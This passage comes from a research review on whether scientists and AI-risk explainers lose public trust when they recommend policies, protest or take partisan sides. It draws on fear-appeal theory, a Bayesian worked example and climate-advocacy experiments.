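Research on fear suggests one way the request could also protect trust. In a model that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people respond to a frightening message in two steps. They first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and if not, they ignore the message. If they feel threatened, they consider whether any response would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to reduce the danger if they find such a response, and otherwise try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as manipulation. On this model, a presenter who explains a catastrophe without suggesting anything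 viewers can do risks losing the trust of the very people who believed the explanation.

Meta-analyses support part of the model. They find that fear appeals, on average, move attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, and work better when they describe an effective response. But researchers define a fear appeal as a message about what will happen to people who don't follow a recommendation, so these studies mostly compare messages that already contain some advice. They provide little evidence about catastrophe claims that come without any.

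Much of the advice also concerned health. Giving up smoking lowers a person's own risk of cancer, but signing a petition about AI helps the signer only if a great many others sign and a government responds. Signing is easy, which satisfies half of Witte's second step, but a reader may well doubt that it would work. In that case, the request could leave her as frightened and helpless as no request at all.

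### What the audience came for

The same call to action may help one speaker and harm another, depending on what the audience thought the speaker was there to do. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012), in *Communicating climate science*, tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, 57 people read either that climate scientists mainly aim to inform the public or that they mainly aim to persuade it to act. Those who read about persuasion trusted climate scientists less and were less willing to take environmentally friendly actions, even though they hadn't seen any message from a scientist.

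In the second experiment, 114 people read one of the same two descriptions, then a text they believed climate scientists had written. People responded better when the text matched the aim they expected scientists to have, whether that was to inform or to persuade. Trust fell when the text didn't match, and the differences in trust statistically accounted for differences in willingness to act.

The informative and persuasive texts differed less than their labels suggest. According to NAAEE's *Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary for environmental educators, both contained the same facts about climate change, but the persuasive text used each fact to correct a false statement placed before it. Because the comparison was between listing facts and debunking false statements, the result may not apply to a request for a law.

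Both experiments were also small, with about 28 people in each group. Groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.75 or larger, roughly twice the average effect of forewarning. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate it. It is plausible that expectations matter, and this fits what Eagly, Wood and Chaiken found about speakers who defied expectations, but we can't determine from these two experiments how much they matter.

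### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how suspicion about a speaker can weaken a warning. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger from AI is real, and a 20 per cent chance that the presenter is a campaigner rather than a neutral informer. She expects a neutral informer to warn her 90 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. She expects a campaigner to warn her 95 per cent of the time if it is real and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. The presenter then gives the warning.

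- Chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91
- Chance of hearing it if the danger isn't real: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20
- Her new belief in the danger: (0.1 × 0.91) ÷ (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.34

The last line is Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of hearing a true warning by the probability of hearing any warning. The same steps give her new belief for other levels of suspicion:

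| Chance that the presenter is a campaigner | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 15% |

If a request at the end of the video raises the viewer's suspicion that the speaker is a campaigner from 20 to 50 per cent, her belief that the danger is real ends up at about 23 per cent instead of about 34. She is still more worried than she was before the video. Even if she were certain that the speaker was a campaigner, the warning would raise her belief a little, because campaigners in this example warn more often when the danger is real.

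Nearly all the loss of trust comes from her estimate that a campaigner would raise a false alarm 60 per cent of the time. If she thought campaigners were as careful as informers but also spoke up about laws, the request would not lower her trust.

The warning itself also makes the sceptical viewer suspicious. She expected the danger not to be real, so she thinks a presenter who only wanted to inform her would probably have reassured her. The warning raises her estimate of the probability that the presenter is a campaigner from 20 to 47 per cent, before he has asked for anything. Sceptical viewers may therefore take a presenter for a campaigner even if he drops the call to action.

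How much a call to action changes a viewer's opinion of the presenter depends on who she thinks makes such requests. For the request to raise her estimate of the chance that the presenter is a campaigner from 20 to 50 per cent, she must think campaigners are four times as likely to end a video that way as presenters who only want to inform. If every science channel asked its viewers to sign things, she would learn almost nothing about the presenter from the request.

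Suppose instead she assumes that anyone who believed in such a danger would ask people to do something about it. She now worries that the presenter is an entertainer who frightens viewers because fear is popular. Like the campaigner, he would give the warning 95 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. If the video ends without a request, she puts the chance that he is an entertainer at 50 per cent. If he asks her to support a law, she puts it at 20 per cent. With the same numbers as before, the request now raises her belief in the danger from about 23 per cent to about 34 per cent.

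### Predictions for an AI explainer

Each mechanism implies a different result if a presenter were to add a request for a licensing law to an otherwise identical video.

| Mechanism | Likely effect of the request | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of one-sided knowledge | Lower objectivity, same honesty | Presenters with a long record of campaigning |
| Suspicion of holding back the truth | Lower honesty | Presenters who would gain money or followers |
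| Persuasion knowledge | Lower sincerity, unless viewers respect the tactic | Channels where nobody expects a pitch |
| Forewarning | Little change in this video, less persuasion in the next | Viewers who disagree and would soon feel the law's effects |
| Reactance | Anger, and perhaps lower goodwill | Requests worded as commands |
| Speaking against one's interest | Higher honesty | People whose own work the law would restrict |
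| Explicit recommendation | More support for the law | Viewers unsure what to conclude from the danger |
| Fear with a response | More willingness to act, less denial | Requests that viewers think could succeed |

Several of these effects could influence the same viewer and partly cancel out. Researchers could separate some of them by giving the same request to different speakers. If Rabinovich and colleagues are right about expectations, a science channel such as SciShow should lose trust by asking viewers to support a law. A group like ControlAI should lose little, and might look evasive if it asked for nothing. If viewers mainly object to commands, both should lose about the same amount of trust. If viewers mainly need something to do about their fear, the request should raise trust in both.

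A second survey some weeks later could also show that people's views of the danger and of the presenter had changed in different ways. In Hovland and Weiss's study, students came to agree more with articles from sources they distrusted, but they didn't come to trust those sources any more.

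## Do climate scientists lose credibility when they recommend a policy?

A call to action should lower trust if it makes people suspect the speaker's motives, and raise it if they are relieved to have something to do. Several research teams have tested which effect is stronger for climate scientists, usually with a fictional scientist who either gives only the facts or also recommends a policy.

### What the scientists fear

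Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews from 2018 with 47 climate experts, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Some feared that advocacy would bias the science, or make people suspect that it had. One thought an advocate could still do valid research but had "lost something in terms of the objectivity". Others worried about scientists who use their authority in one subject to give opinions on another. A physicist who knows how carbon dioxide warms the air may know little about taxes, and most of her audience can't tell where her expertise stops. Saying that she speaks only as a citizen may not help, because interviewees found that audiences still treated them as authorities.

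Much of the fear concerned colleagues. Scientists rely on peers to judge their work, and Messling and colleagues describe losing peers' trust as the main concern about suspected bias. One interviewee recalled a senior researcher who publicly accused a group of colleagues of seeking exposure and fame. Some younger scientists wanted to advocate but planned to establish their reputations first. Others feared spillover, expecting to be "tarred with the same brush" when colleagues spoke out.

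Interviewees who favoured speaking out also appealed to duty and to the credibility of science. One compared a silent climate scientist to a doctor who doesn't tell a patient about a cancer. Another had kept quiet on policy and still faced accusations of siding with opponents of action. If audiences often interpret silence that way, a scientist can't protect her reputation just by leaving out the recommendation. Messling and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether audiences do interpret silence that way.

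Fear doesn't stop all scientists from advocating. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a survey in which 29 per cent of scientists already engaged in advocacy and 58 per cent were willing to. Experiments on the public can test whether audiences will trust these scientists less, but not whether their colleagues will. An AI researcher who fronts a petition could likewise keep the public's trust but lose standing in her own department.

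### Six posts by Dr Wilson

John Kotcher, a communication researcher at George Mason University, told Eos, a news magazine for Earth scientists, that scientific institutions put a lot of pressure on researchers to avoid anything resembling advocacy. In 2017 he and his colleagues published a test of whether the public would punish it. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, describes the design. A nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans read a short biography of the fictional Dave Wilson, whom Beall and colleagues also used. They then read one of six Facebook posts under his name, in which he did one of the following:

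- reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million
- added the risks and effects of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies for limiting it
- urged action without saying which
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Wilson's credibility fell only when he called for nuclear plants, which made readers see him as less competent and less trustworthy. Readers noticed the advocacy in other posts too, but mostly didn't think less of him for it. According to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, they saw more personal politics and more intent to persuade in some of the stronger messages.

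Kotcher and his colleagues offered several explanations for the nuclear result. Just over half of Americans in a 2014 poll opposed building nuclear plants, so many readers may have disliked the proposal. Some may have suspected Wilson of using climate change as an excuse to expand nuclear power. The paper also suggests, in a passage quoted by IFLScience, that people who wrongly blame nuclear power for climate change might doubt a scientist who recommended it as a solution.

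If Wilson lost credibility because the proposal was unpopular, someone making a video about AI can safely ask for any law that most viewers like. If the cause was suspicion about Wilson's motives, even a popular law could hurt a presenter who seems to have wanted it all along and to be using the danger as a convenient argument. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because only one proposal lowered Wilson's credibility and it had all three problems.

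The other posts may also have reduced Wilson's credibility without the experiment detecting it. About 206 people read each post, and a comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.28. If the true loss were d = 0.15, the same as the loss in perceived competence that Thürmer and colleagues measured for activists, the comparison would miss it about two times in three.

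The evidence on spillover to colleagues is weaker still. The university's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), reports that five of the six posts also did not harm the credibility of Wilson's colleagues. But only some participants read that Wilson was a climate scientist. The rest read that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station, and rated their trust in weathercasters. If the two groups were equal in size, about 103 people per post rated climate scientists, enough to probably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or larger. One post by one man is unlikely to change trust in a whole profession that much.

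Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. IFLScience reports that conservatives generally rated Wilson lower than liberals did, but we can't tell from that whether his advocacy widened the gap. Suppose half the readers were conservative, and a post lowered his rating by 0.2 among them and raised it by 0.2 among everyone else. The average would not change, and a test comparing the two groups' reactions would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

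### Flu shots and solar panels

Kotcher also worked on Beall and colleagues' experiment, which varied the subject as well as the request. They surveyed 2,453 American adults in late 2015. Each read an excerpt from a newspaper opinion piece by Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson gave only the facts, or added either a mild proposal or a controversial one, making twelve versions with about 204 readers each. A separate sample of 202 people had rated the controversial proposals as more controversial than the mild ones.

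The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility compared with the facts alone, in points on the eight-point scale.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand washing | +0.22 | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 | Restrictions on medicinal use | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal development | +0.26 |
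| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.29 | A law mandating a remedy | +0.01 |

Four of the eight changes were statistically significant: the loss over flu shots, both gains on severe weather, and the gain for solar rebates. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.42, so the loss corresponds to a d of −0.27 and each gain to about 0.2. The loss is the most secure result because it was significant at p < 0.001, while the gains were significant only at p < 0.05. With eight comparisons, one or two false positives at the 0.05 level wouldn't be surprising.

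The estimated effect of the controversial climate proposal was 0.01, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of about a quarter of a point to a gain of the same size. The experiment rules out severe damage to the scientist's reputation, but not modest damage.

Controversy explains only part of the pattern. On a 5-point controversy scale, readers rated flu shots highest of the four controversial proposals at 3.64, followed by the climate law at 3.51, marijuana restrictions at 3.25 and coastal limits at 3.20. The more controversial the proposal, the less credible they found Wilson. But this compares only four proposals, and Wilson's credibility was 0.39 points lower with flu shots than with the climate law, though the two were almost equally controversial. Beall and colleagues suspect that Wilson lost the most credibility over flu shots because they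 would affect everyone's body, whereas most people own no land on the coast. That would fit Wood and Quinn's finding that people resist persuasion most when the consequences for them are immediate.

The gains may be partly due to the wording. In the flu texts, both proposals came with an assurance that research by Wilson and many other experts showed the action to be effective, which readers of the facts alone didn't get. Some readers may have trusted Wilson more after a proposal because they were told there was evidence for it. A presenter who ends a video with "sign the petition" makes a request without that assurance, and may not see the same gain.

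#### What readers thought Wilson wanted

Beall and colleagues also asked readers how far they agreed that each of six motives lay behind Wilson's article. The answers allow a mediation analysis, which splits a change in credibility into parts that go through different beliefs. For each motive, the researcher multiplies the change in how strongly readers believed in it by the amount that credibility rose or fell with each extra point of belief. The results for compulsory flu shots were as follows, with small discrepancies from rounding:

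| Perceived motive | Change in belief | Change in credibility per point | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the public | −0.37 | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| Informing the public | −0.68 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Evaluating the evidence | −0.13 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Personal promotion | +0.31 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Political views | +0.54 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Persuading people to act | +0.50 | +0.12 | +0.06 |

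Readers' opinions of Wilson's motives account for 0.21 of the 0.38-point loss. Some readers may have believed that he meant well and still resented being told to get vaccinated, as the theory of reactance would predict. For solar rebates, the six motives account for 0.25 of the 0.29-point gain, and the largest part again comes from the belief that Wilson wanted to serve the public.

On all four topics, people who read either proposal thought Wilson was more eager to persuade them than people who read the facts did. That belief was not associated with lower credibility on any topic, and for flu and climate change it was associated with higher credibility. This counts against the simplest version of persuasion knowledge, in which people trust a speaker less as soon as they recognise an attempt to persuade them. Trust seems to depend more on who they think the speaker is trying to benefit.

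Climate scientists may have room to gain credibility. *There is not one public* (Bhatti and Wald, 2026) cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23 per cent of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate researchers' findings most of the time.

The analysis can't prove that beliefs about motives caused the changes in credibility. Beall and colleagues randomly assigned the articles, but readers formed their own opinions of Wilson's motives. A reader who liked Wilson for any reason would probably rate both his motives and his honesty highly. Beall and colleagues also measured each motive with only one question, so the answers are noisy.

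Beall and colleagues noticed only after the survey that their credibility scale had eight buttons, with the labels 1 to 7 in the gaps between them. Every group saw the same faulty scale, so the mistake is unlikely to have favoured one version of the article. It could have made answers less precise, which would hide small effects.

### Less objective, but no less honest

In a survey published in 2021, Cologna and three colleagues asked Germans and Americans about policy advocacy by climate scientists. According to a summary by van Sebille and colleagues, 74 per cent of Americans and 70 per cent of Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate actively for specific policies. Advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and it made people more likely to think the scientist acted in society's interest.

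The loss of objectivity may be more serious for a catastrophe claim than for a proposal about gardens or solar panels. In the worked example about campaigners, the viewer discounted the warning because she expected campaigners to raise many false alarms. An honest but one-sided speaker also raises false alarms. If viewers see a presenter as less objective, they can therefore become less worried about AI even if they rate him as honest as before.

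The survey questions were about advocacy in general, and people who welcome it in principle may object to a particular demand. Acceptance in the survey did vary with the policy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people published in 2025, has the same limitation. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and agreed that they should engage more in society and policymaking, but someone who agrees with this could still distrust a scientist who recommends a carbon tax.

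*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (2025) found that trust in climate scientists among 69,534 people in 68 countries was moderately high, but slightly lower than trust in scientists in general. The gap was larger among people on the political right, although it varied a good deal between countries. Decades of advocacy could have produced this gap, but so could climate science's findings, since people who dislike regulation have reason to resent a field whose results seem to call for it. We can't separate these causes with a survey taken at one time.

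Cologna's later Swiss experiments, in *The Communication of Value Judgements*, show how much trust depends on the audience's existing opinions. In the first experiment, policy support, climate concern, political views, age and gender together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in trust among readers of the milder tweet and 55 per cent among readers of the stronger one.

The second experiment had 819 participants, who closely matched the Swiss population in age, gender and education. Each saw tweets from sportsmen and scientists, with the scientists' names blurred. Some of the scientists' tweets recommended a policy as an effective way to limit climate change, and others also attacked existing policy as inadequate. There was no overall difference in trust, either when the scientist wanted higher carbon taxes or when the scientist wanted larger subsidies for renewable energy.

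Neither Swiss experiment included a scientist who recommended no policy. The results therefore suggest that a blunt recommendation reduces trust no more than a polite one, but they can't show how much either reduces trust compared with making no recommendation. The researchers also removed 64 of the original 883 participants in the second experiment because their trust ratings were at least two standard deviations from the average. This can remove careless answers, but it would also remove people whose ratings were extremely low because a tweet had angered them.

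### The readers who weren't worried

The Dutch experiment did include a neutral text. In January 2025, van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 people an article about the climate benefits of green gardens by an invented professor, Ben van Weel. Of these, 505 read a neutral 331-word version that gave the facts. The other 491 read a 425-word version in which van Weel also told them to remove their tiles and said he thought the government should encourage greener gardens, for example with financial aid.

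The researchers had preregistered a prediction that credibility would not differ, but readers rated the advocating professor slightly more credible. Average scores were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, and the reported p-value of 0.005 implies an effect of about d = 0.18. The difference was clear only when the researchers compared the two texts directly. Half the readers of each text had also seen a chart, and the other half a photograph. When the researchers split readers into these four groups and corrected for multiple comparisons, no two groups differed significantly.

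Readers who had reported less concern about climate change before seeing the article did not share in the gain. More concerned readers rated the professor higher in both versions, but the difference was larger when he advocated. Readers with little concern rated him relatively lower as an advocate than as a neutral expert, while very concerned readers rated him relatively higher.

That would be an unwelcome result for anyone who makes explainers, because the presenter would gain trust among people who already agree with him and lose it among those he most needs to convince. A maker who looked only at the average would see a small improvement and keep the request.

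The evidence for this split is fairly weak. Chance would produce a difference that large about three times in a hundred, and a similar test using general trust in science found nothing significant. Van Sebille and colleagues also warn that readers may have been reacting to the theme rather than the advocacy. In the larger Swiss experiment, people who opposed the policy did not react differently to the stronger tweet. That experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting such a split, but both tweets recommended a policy, so opponents may have disliked both equally.

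Green gardens are also an easy subject for an advocate. Fewer than one reader in ten scored the professor below 3 out of 7, which left little room for scores to rise and suggests that few people objected to anything. Even among readers of the advocating version, fewer than 40 per cent agreed that it mostly gave the author's opinion. A demand to ban a technology that many people use at work would be much harder to mistake for neutral information.

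The small gain in credibility did not come with a general gain in motivation. Van Sebille and colleagues asked readers with gardens whether they felt called to make them greener. Owners of mostly tiled gardens, who had the most left to do, seemed to respond slightly better to the neutral text, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The only significant difference was among owners of mostly green gardens, between those who read the advocating text with the photograph and those who read the neutral text with the chart. The groups were much smaller than in the main comparison, so the study may have missed a modest effect on motivation.

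An average from either country also combines very different audiences. Bhatti and Wald sorted 927 Americans into five groups by how they rated scientists, from the Enthusiasts to the Estranged. Every group, including the Estranged, rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill, and a political request is most likely to affect how people judge those last two. The same request could raise a presenter's ratings if his channel attracts Enthusiasts, but would confirm the suspicions of the Estranged.

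### When scientists speak together

All these experiments presented scientists as individuals, whereas AI safety campaigns often present many experts at once, as in the 2023 statement on extinction and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. Climate scientists also make collective appeals. Before a Swiss referendum in June 2023, more than 200 researchers publicly supported a climate protection law. Reto Knutti, a climate scientist who co-authored Cologna's survey of Germans and Americans, argued in *Why we are taking a stand on the Swiss Climate Protection Law* that scientists should be able to share their expertise and help shape opinion.

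*How scientists' collective climate advocacy affects public trust in scientists* (Giles, 2024, IOP Publishing) examines voting behaviour as a second outcome. Voting is worth measuring separately because a letter could persuade people to support a law without improving their opinion of the scientists who signed it. It could also reduce trust in the signatories and still win the vote, a result many of them would consider worthwhile.

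A joint letter may affect readers differently from a post by Dr Wilson. Readers can attribute one scientist's recommendation to his personal politics, but 200 signatures are harder to dismiss that way. The Swiss signatories all worked in climate, energy, the environment or related areas of political and social science, which partly addresses the worry about scientists who speak outside their field. A letter on AI that anyone can sign would not have that advantage.

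On the other hand, a letter probably makes spillover more likely. Readers who dislike Wilson's proposal can decide that Wilson is unusual among climate scientists, but if 200 climate scientists sign a proposal, readers who dislike it may conclude that the whole field has an agenda and also blame colleagues who refused to sign. Trust in climate scientists stayed much the same in Kotcher's experiment, but that was after a single post, so the result gives little reason to dismiss this risk.

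### A review by some of the same researchers

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why scientists advocate and what happens when they do. According to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the review found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility, public trust or support for climate action. Any effects tended to be modest, and the outcome depended on the issue, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political setting.

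"No consistent evidence" could mean two things. Advocacy might make almost no difference to credibility anywhere, with the occasional positive or negative result arising by chance. A presenter could then ask viewers for anything. Or advocacy might help in some cases and hurt in others, which would explain why the results disagree. What the presenter asks for and who is watching would then matter a great deal. Beall and colleagues' experiment favours the second reading, at least for flu shots, where the loss of credibility was too large to attribute easily to chance.

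The review is a narrative review, which describes and compares studies in words, so it can't settle this with numbers. A meta-analysis would pool the results to estimate the average effect and how much the true effect varies between settings. It could also put an upper limit on the typical loss of credibility, which most of these experiments are too small to do alone.

Several of the reviewers had studied the subject themselves. Cologna led the survey of Germans and Americans and worked on the Swiss experiments, and Messling and van Eck reported the interviews with climate scientists. Dablander and Sachisthal had tested public reactions to scientists at protests in *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025). People who know a small field well are natural choices to review it, and nothing suggests that they favoured their own results. But the studies are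 less independent than their number implies, because some of them share authors. Kotcher's experiment and Beall and colleagues' have Dr Wilson and four other authors in common, and Cologna links the survey to the Swiss experiments. A team with no stake in the earlier work could test the findings better by collecting the original data from all the studies and checking whether the least sympathetic readers lost trust in each one.

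## Do protest and party politics cost more than a policy recommendation?

Scientists who recommended a policy rarely lost much trust. The largest clear loss, about a quarter of a standard deviation, came when Dr Wilson recommended compulsory flu shots. Researchers have since measured losses more than twice as large for a scientist arrested at a blockade and for a journal that endorsed a presidential candidate. But they compared the arrested scientist with a helpful teacher, and the journal's loss was almost entirely among supporters of the other candidate, so neither figure is directly comparable with Wilson's.

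### Rallies and arrests

The activist in Thürmer and colleagues' first survey belonged to environmental groups, attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Readers thought the activist slightly less competent (d = 0.15) and slightly more hypocritical (d = 0.10) than the scientist who only communicated research. Ratings of morality and friendliness hardly differed.

Even these small differences may not be due to the rallies. The activist scientist also told readers that the research was closely aligned with personal passions and politics, while the other scientist promised to convey findings "as a neutral expert". The differences might have been smaller if the activist had marched but said nothing about mixing research with politics.

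The second survey, of 636 Americans, described more disruptive conduct. The activist scientist organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or methane gas into a port. The other scientist taught classes, organised a lecture series and answered questions from students and colleagues.

| Measure | Teacher | Arrested activist | Effect size (d) |
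|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | −0.63 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | −0.47 |
| Benevolence (1–7) | 6.07 | 5.07 | −0.67 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 1.75 | 2.49 | +0.52 |
| Credibility of findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | −0.54 |
| Reader's intention to act (0–10) | 6.99 | 6.31 | −0.23 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | −0.25 |

The activist still scored well below the middle of the scale for hypocrisy and above the middle of every other scale, so readers admired the activist less but did not reject him or her. The losses were larger among people on the political right and people with little trust in science. Readers who described themselves as activists also rated the arrested scientist lower, but their ratings of the findings' credibility fell by less than half as much.

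Some of the gap may come from how the teacher was described. The description mentions "evidence-based information", which nearly amounts to calling this scientist credible. The expertise scale also included whether each scientist was helpful or hindering, and blocking trains literally hinders people. A scientist who only did research would have been a more neutral comparison.

In both surveys, every participant also rated both scientists, which makes the estimates more precise but can widen the gap between the ratings. Someone who has just rated a patient teacher may find the activist less professional than if they had read about the activist alone. Participants who see the same questions a second time can also guess that the researchers are comparing the two scientists. Most viewers of an explainer see only one presenter and have no such comparison to make.

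Thürmer and colleagues randomized the order of the profiles and published their data, so anyone can test for a contrast effect by using only each person's first rating. They also report that the effect of activism did not depend significantly on "completion time". If that term means whether a profile came first or second, the result is some evidence that contrast did not produce the whole gap.

### Endorsing a protest or joining it

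A larger experiment seems to contradict these results. Dablander and colleagues ran it as a registered report, so the journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data. They showed 2,856 Americans a newspaper article, based on real events in New York, about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions the protest was a legal march, and in others police arrested the protesters. The article either mentioned only ordinary citizens, said that an environmental scientist called Alex Fraser endorsed the protest, or said that Fraser took part in it.

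Readers trusted Fraser about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it. Dablander and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 1.85, meaning the answers were 1.85 times as probable if joining made no difference to trust as if it made some difference. This is only weak evidence for no difference, and average trust was slightly higher when he joined.

The comparison can't show whether readers would have trusted Fraser more if he had stayed away from the protest. Suppose they would rate him 4.0 out of 5 if he only did research, and 3.6 if he either endorsed or joined a protest. Dablander and colleagues would find no difference between endorsing and joining, even though either one lowered his rating by 0.4 points. They couldn't ask about trust in Fraser in the version with only ordinary citizens, because he didn't appear in it. Thürmer and colleagues make the same criticism, and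 the two sets of results are compatible if scientists lose most of the trust when they first take the protesters' side.

Many readers may also have paid little attention to Fraser. When asked how the article portrayed the protest, only 29 per cent of those who had read about him mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing it. If only they noticed him, an effect of d = 0.3 among them would average about 0.09 across the whole group. Others may have noticed him but not mentioned him.

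Unlike Thürmer and colleagues' surveys, the experiment directly compares a legal march with a protest that led to arrests. Readers supported the activists much less when police arrested them, and thought the protest far more radical. Yet the evidence leaned slightly against the arrests having any effect on trust in Fraser. The apparent jump between Thürmer and colleagues' two surveys, from 0.15 for rallies to 0.63 for an arrest, may therefore be partly because the surveys compared the activists with different scientists.

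#### Does protest at least win people over?

Fraser's involvement brought the protesters little benefit. Dablander and colleagues had predicted that readers would oppose oil drilling most when he joined the protest, less when he only endorsed it, and least when he was absent. Readers' answers were 44 times as probable if his role made no difference as they were if that prediction was right. His involvement also didn't lead readers to donate more of a possible $100 prize to climate groups.

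Protest may raise worry about the danger more readily than it changes opinions on drilling. In an experiment Friedman published in 2024, college students worried more about climate change after reading about a scientist arrested for protesting, and they did not find the scientist less credible. Thürmer and colleagues object that Friedman had no non-activist comparison, but in their own introduction they mention a comparison with a scientist who only taught. Dablander and colleagues mention it too. If Friedman did include that comparison, the audience more likely explains the disagreement, since the students leaned left and strongly supported environmental action.

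In *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, Brehm and Gruhl (2024) used German survey data to study the effect of real protests. They found that the share of people concerned about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points in the two weeks after a protest. According to Dablander and colleagues, the rise did not differ significantly between types of protest. The result shows that a protest can raise concern about a danger even where many people dislike the protesters, but it doesn't show what happened to trust in any scientist, because the protesters were mostly ordinary citizens.

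### Taking a party's side

Many academics already reveal their politics online. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, analysed Twitter posts by about 98,000 American academics between 2016 and 2022. Some 44 per cent of the academics had taken a side on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 per cent of other American users.

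To find out how political posts affect academics' credibility, researchers asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 10, according to the University of Bath's *Political posts on X could harm academics’ credibility, new study finds*. The table compares these academics with politically neutral ones.

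| Academic's posts | Credibility | Willingness to read the academic's opinion piece |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |

Stronger posts lowered ratings more on both sides, and a second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results. The larger penalty for strong Republicans may not be due to party alone, because the posts chosen for each side could have differed in how extreme they sounded. The percentages aren't effect sizes, so without the spread of individual ratings we can't say whether a 7 per cent fall is larger or smaller than the loss for attending rallies.

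The loss of trust depended heavily on the reader's party. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic academics about equally and trusted Republican ones less. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican academics. An academic with followers on only one side could post about politics for years and see little sign of lost trust.

In a further test, Republicans found economists less credible when they shared research on a politically charged topic that conflicted with Republicans' own views, and less credible still when the economists also signalled left-wing politics. An explainer that makes no political requests may therefore still lose some viewers' trust if its subject is already associated with one political side.

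#### When a journal endorses a candidate

Before the 2020 American election, the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. A random half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about Nature's new page design.

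Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated Nature as much less well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and less impartial (by 0.63). Biden supporters rated it as slightly better informed (by 0.11), and their view of its impartiality did not change significantly. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. The endorsement reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for Nature's article from 37 to 23 per cent. It did not noticeably change opinions of the two candidates.

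Averaged across both camps, weighted by their share of participants, ratings of how well informed Nature was fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, the same drop as Wilson's over flu shots. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that endorsing a presidential candidate damages credibility no more than proposing a vaccine mandate, although among Trump supporters the damage was about three times as large.

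The endorsement did not clearly reduce belief in a factual claim that participants thought came from Nature. Everyone read a statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely as those who didn't to believe the statement, and to believe in human-caused climate change. The experiment could have missed a drop in belief of up to about 0.15 standard deviations. Most Americans had also heard this claim many times and made up their minds. A claim that AI could kill everyone is less familiar, so viewers may rely more on what they think of the person making it.

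The loss was greatest among people the endorsement surprised. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had done so. People who already consider a source partisan learn little from another partisan statement, so a speaker with a neutral reputation can lose the most trust by making a first partisan statement.

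Later experiments covered more journals and added the 2024 election. Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, showed 6,281 people a neutral description of a journal, with or without excerpts from its endorsement. The endorsement lowered trust in science among conservatives and moderates. Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, reports that liberals' responses were small and not statistically significant. The losses among moderates matter for campaigners who expect to offend only committed opponents.

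#### A march that looked partisan

The organisers of the March for Science in April 2017 called it political but not partisan. Pielke cites a survey at three of the marches that found one Republican among 110 scientists. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same Americans a few days before and after the event. Liberals' opinion of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, but attitudes to scientific research hardly changed.

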